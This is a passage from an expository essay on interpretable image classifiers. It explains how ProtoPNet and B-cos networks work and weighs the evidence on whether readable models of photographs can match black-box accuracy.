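Rudin's group therefore took another route for images and built neural networks with an interpretable decision step. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which names a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures:

1. The convolutional layers of an ordinary network, pretrained on ImageNet, turn the photograph into a 7×7 grid of feature lists.
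2. The network compares each list with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. A squared distance of d² gives a similarity of log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. Each prototype keeps only its best match in the grid.
3. A weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities gives the score for each species.

In their example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. With those weights, the two prototypes contribute 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the clay-colored sparrow's score and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the Brewer's sparrow's.

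Training pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest training patch, as in ProtoTree, but considers only patches from the prototype's own species. The prototypes resemble the visual words of the hand-engineered pipelines, except that a deep network learns the features used to compare patches.

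Chen and colleagues report that their network classified birds and cars with accuracy comparable to the same kind of network without prototypes. They trained on bird photographs that had already been cropped to the bird, which removes much of the distracting background. A variant called Gen-ProtoPNet, which allows prototypes of different shapes, classified chest X-rays as normal, COVID or pneumonia. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports its accuracy as 87.27%, compared with 88.54% for the baseline.

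The similarities are part of the network's actual computation, but two patches can be close in its feature space without looking alike to a person. In the HIVE studies, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's. Conversely, noise and JPEG compression that a person may hardly notice can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores, according to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021). The same review says that ProtoPNet's interpretability does not reduce its performance.

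Even when a match looks right, a picture of a sparrow's head doesn't show whether the network matched its colour, shape or feather texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain what ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to.

### B-cos networks

B-cos networks change every layer instead of only the last. An ordinary weighted sum w · x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. It can therefore be large just because the input is strong, even if the match is poor. A B-cos unit fixes the length of w at 1 and raises the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

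output = ‖x‖ · |cos(x, w)|^B · sign(cos(x, w))

Suppose x has length 10 and B is 2. If x matches the weights well, with a cosine of 0.9, the output is 8.1, where an ordinary unit would give 9. If the match is poor, with a cosine of 0.3, the output is 0.9, where an ordinary unit would give 3. The unit can therefore produce a large output only if training aligns its weights with patterns that occur in the images.

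Each unit's output is still a weighted sum of its inputs, multiplied by a factor that depends on the image. For any one image, all the layers therefore combine into a single list of weights per class. The class score is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions, because the units have no biases, which would add amounts that don't come from any pixel. A programmer can display the list as a picture, much like a linear classifier's template, except that the weights change with each image.

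*B-cos Networks* (2022) measured how raising B affects accuracy on CIFAR-10. A simple network scored 93.5% with B at 1, where the units are ordinary weighted sums, and 92.4% with B at 2.5, the highest value tested. Raising B improved localisation, meaning that the evidence more reliably fell on the right part of the picture. On ImageNet, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports 77.0% for a ResNet-152 after 90 passes through the data, and 80.2% after 600 passes with more altered copies of the images. The ordinary ResNet-152 in Wan and colleagues' list scored 78.31%. The 77.0% result is the fairer comparison because ordinary networks also improve with longer training.

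| Interpretable network | Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-ProtoPNet | chest X-rays | 87.27% | 88.54% | 1.3 |
| CHiQPM (2025), five features per class | birds | 85.3% | 86.6% | 1.3 |
| CHiQPM (2025), five features per class | ImageNet | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.8 |
| B-cos ResNet-152, 90 passes | ImageNet | 77.0% | 78.31%, trained separately | 1.3 |

Like BagNets, B-cos networks provide additive evidence, but down to single pixels, and they have the same weakness. A reader can see how much each pixel counted, but 152 layers compute the weights for that image, and the picture doesn't show why they produced those weights.

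### Three claims under one name

People who say that interpretability costs no accuracy in vision may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

One version of the claim is that a readable model of raw pixels can match a black box. Several models do this on MNIST, if "readable" means only that each operation makes sense. On photographs, no published model comes close. The best model made of rules, trees or logic gates and trained only on CIFAR-10's pixels and labels scored 75.4%, about 19 points below a small convolutional network. *ResoLUT*'s lookup tables did much better, but they copied a trained ResNet.

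Another claim, that a network with a readable last step can match an ordinary network, is nearly right. The accuracy gaps in the table are all close to one point, and neural-backed decision trees do about as well. Accuracy drops further when the readable step has to use human concepts. In the 2026 Concept Flow Models, tying decisions to phrases lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 8.3 points. The claim also covers only a small part of the model, since a deep network still supplies the features.

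The strongest claim is that an accurate, readable model of pixels exists but nobody has found it. Poor benchmark scores don't rule this out, because they may reflect a poor search. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, based on a small logic puzzle, the greedy method CART built a tree with 16 leaves and 69.44% test accuracy. A program that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size found a tree with nine leaves and 73.15% test accuracy. Such programs can handle thousands of examples and tens of yes-or-no inputs in a reasonable time, but the work often grows exponentially with the number of inputs. MNIST is much larger, with 60,000 examples and 784 pixels, each with many possible thresholds.

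Better training has already made oblique trees and logic-gate networks much more accurate. But it has hardly helped trees that test one pixel at each split, so their form seems to limit them more than the training method does.

The claim's plausibility depends on how large a readable model may be. With no limit on size, it is trivially true, since a ResNet running on a chip is already a circuit of logic gates. It is almost certainly false for ImageNet if the model must fit on one page, because a single line for each of the 1,000 classes would fill about 20 pages, and one line per breed is unlikely to be enough to tell 120 breeds of dog apart. People would probably have to consult a readable ImageNet classifier entry by entry, with each entry written in terms they understand. Nobody has built such a classifier, and there seems to be no proof that it is impossible.

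### Features that nobody can list

One reason to doubt that such a model exists is that perception may depend on a huge number of learned features, most of which have no name. Rudin and colleagues themselves write that it is hard in practice to say what all of a network's concepts could be. There could be thousands, from colours and textures in the early layers to objects and weather in the later ones.

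One method, concept whitening, trains a layer so that each chosen concept, such as "lamp" or "bed", has its own neuron. This reportedly doesn't hurt accuracy, but the method leaves other neurons unconstrained to handle the remaining information, so the result doesn't show that the named concepts alone are enough. Choosing the concepts is also difficult. A network may need only the light from a lamp to recognise a bedroom, so forcing it to detect whole lamps could make it less accurate. Methods that discover concepts without labels had worked on faces and single objects by 2021, but not on whole scenes.

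In ProtoPNet, a deep network gets from pixels to recognisable features, and pointing at those features doesn't explain that step. A defender of prototype networks can reply that nobody has to list the features in advance, as long as people recognise them when they see them. Rudin starts from how experts explain their decisions to one another, often by pointing, and this is a reasonable standard for an explanation between people. But an ornithologist who points at a wing bar relies on a listener who can already see wing bars.

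### Pixels as units

The other view is that transparent classifiers struggle with images because they use pixels as units, not because vision is special. Rudin's thesis was always about meaningful features, such as a blood-pressure reading. If a hospital stored only photographs of the gauge, predicting disease from blood pressure would become a vision problem. A short list of rules about pixels would probably fail at it, even though the relation between blood pressure and disease would be just as simple.

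On this view, researchers should describe images in better units before trying to build a readable model. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) does this for scene understanding, using graphs that describe the scene instead of pixels, and studies the Rashomon sets of models trained on those graphs. But if a neural network produces the graphs from the camera's pictures, the system still contains a black box at an earlier step.

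If the only problem is that pixels are the wrong units, well-designed units should let simple models catch up. Wavelet coefficients nearly doubled a linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but still left it more than 22 percentage points behind a ResNet-18. Nobody has written down units that close the rest of the gap without learning them in a deep network. For now, this favours the view that recognising objects in photographs takes features that people can't list.
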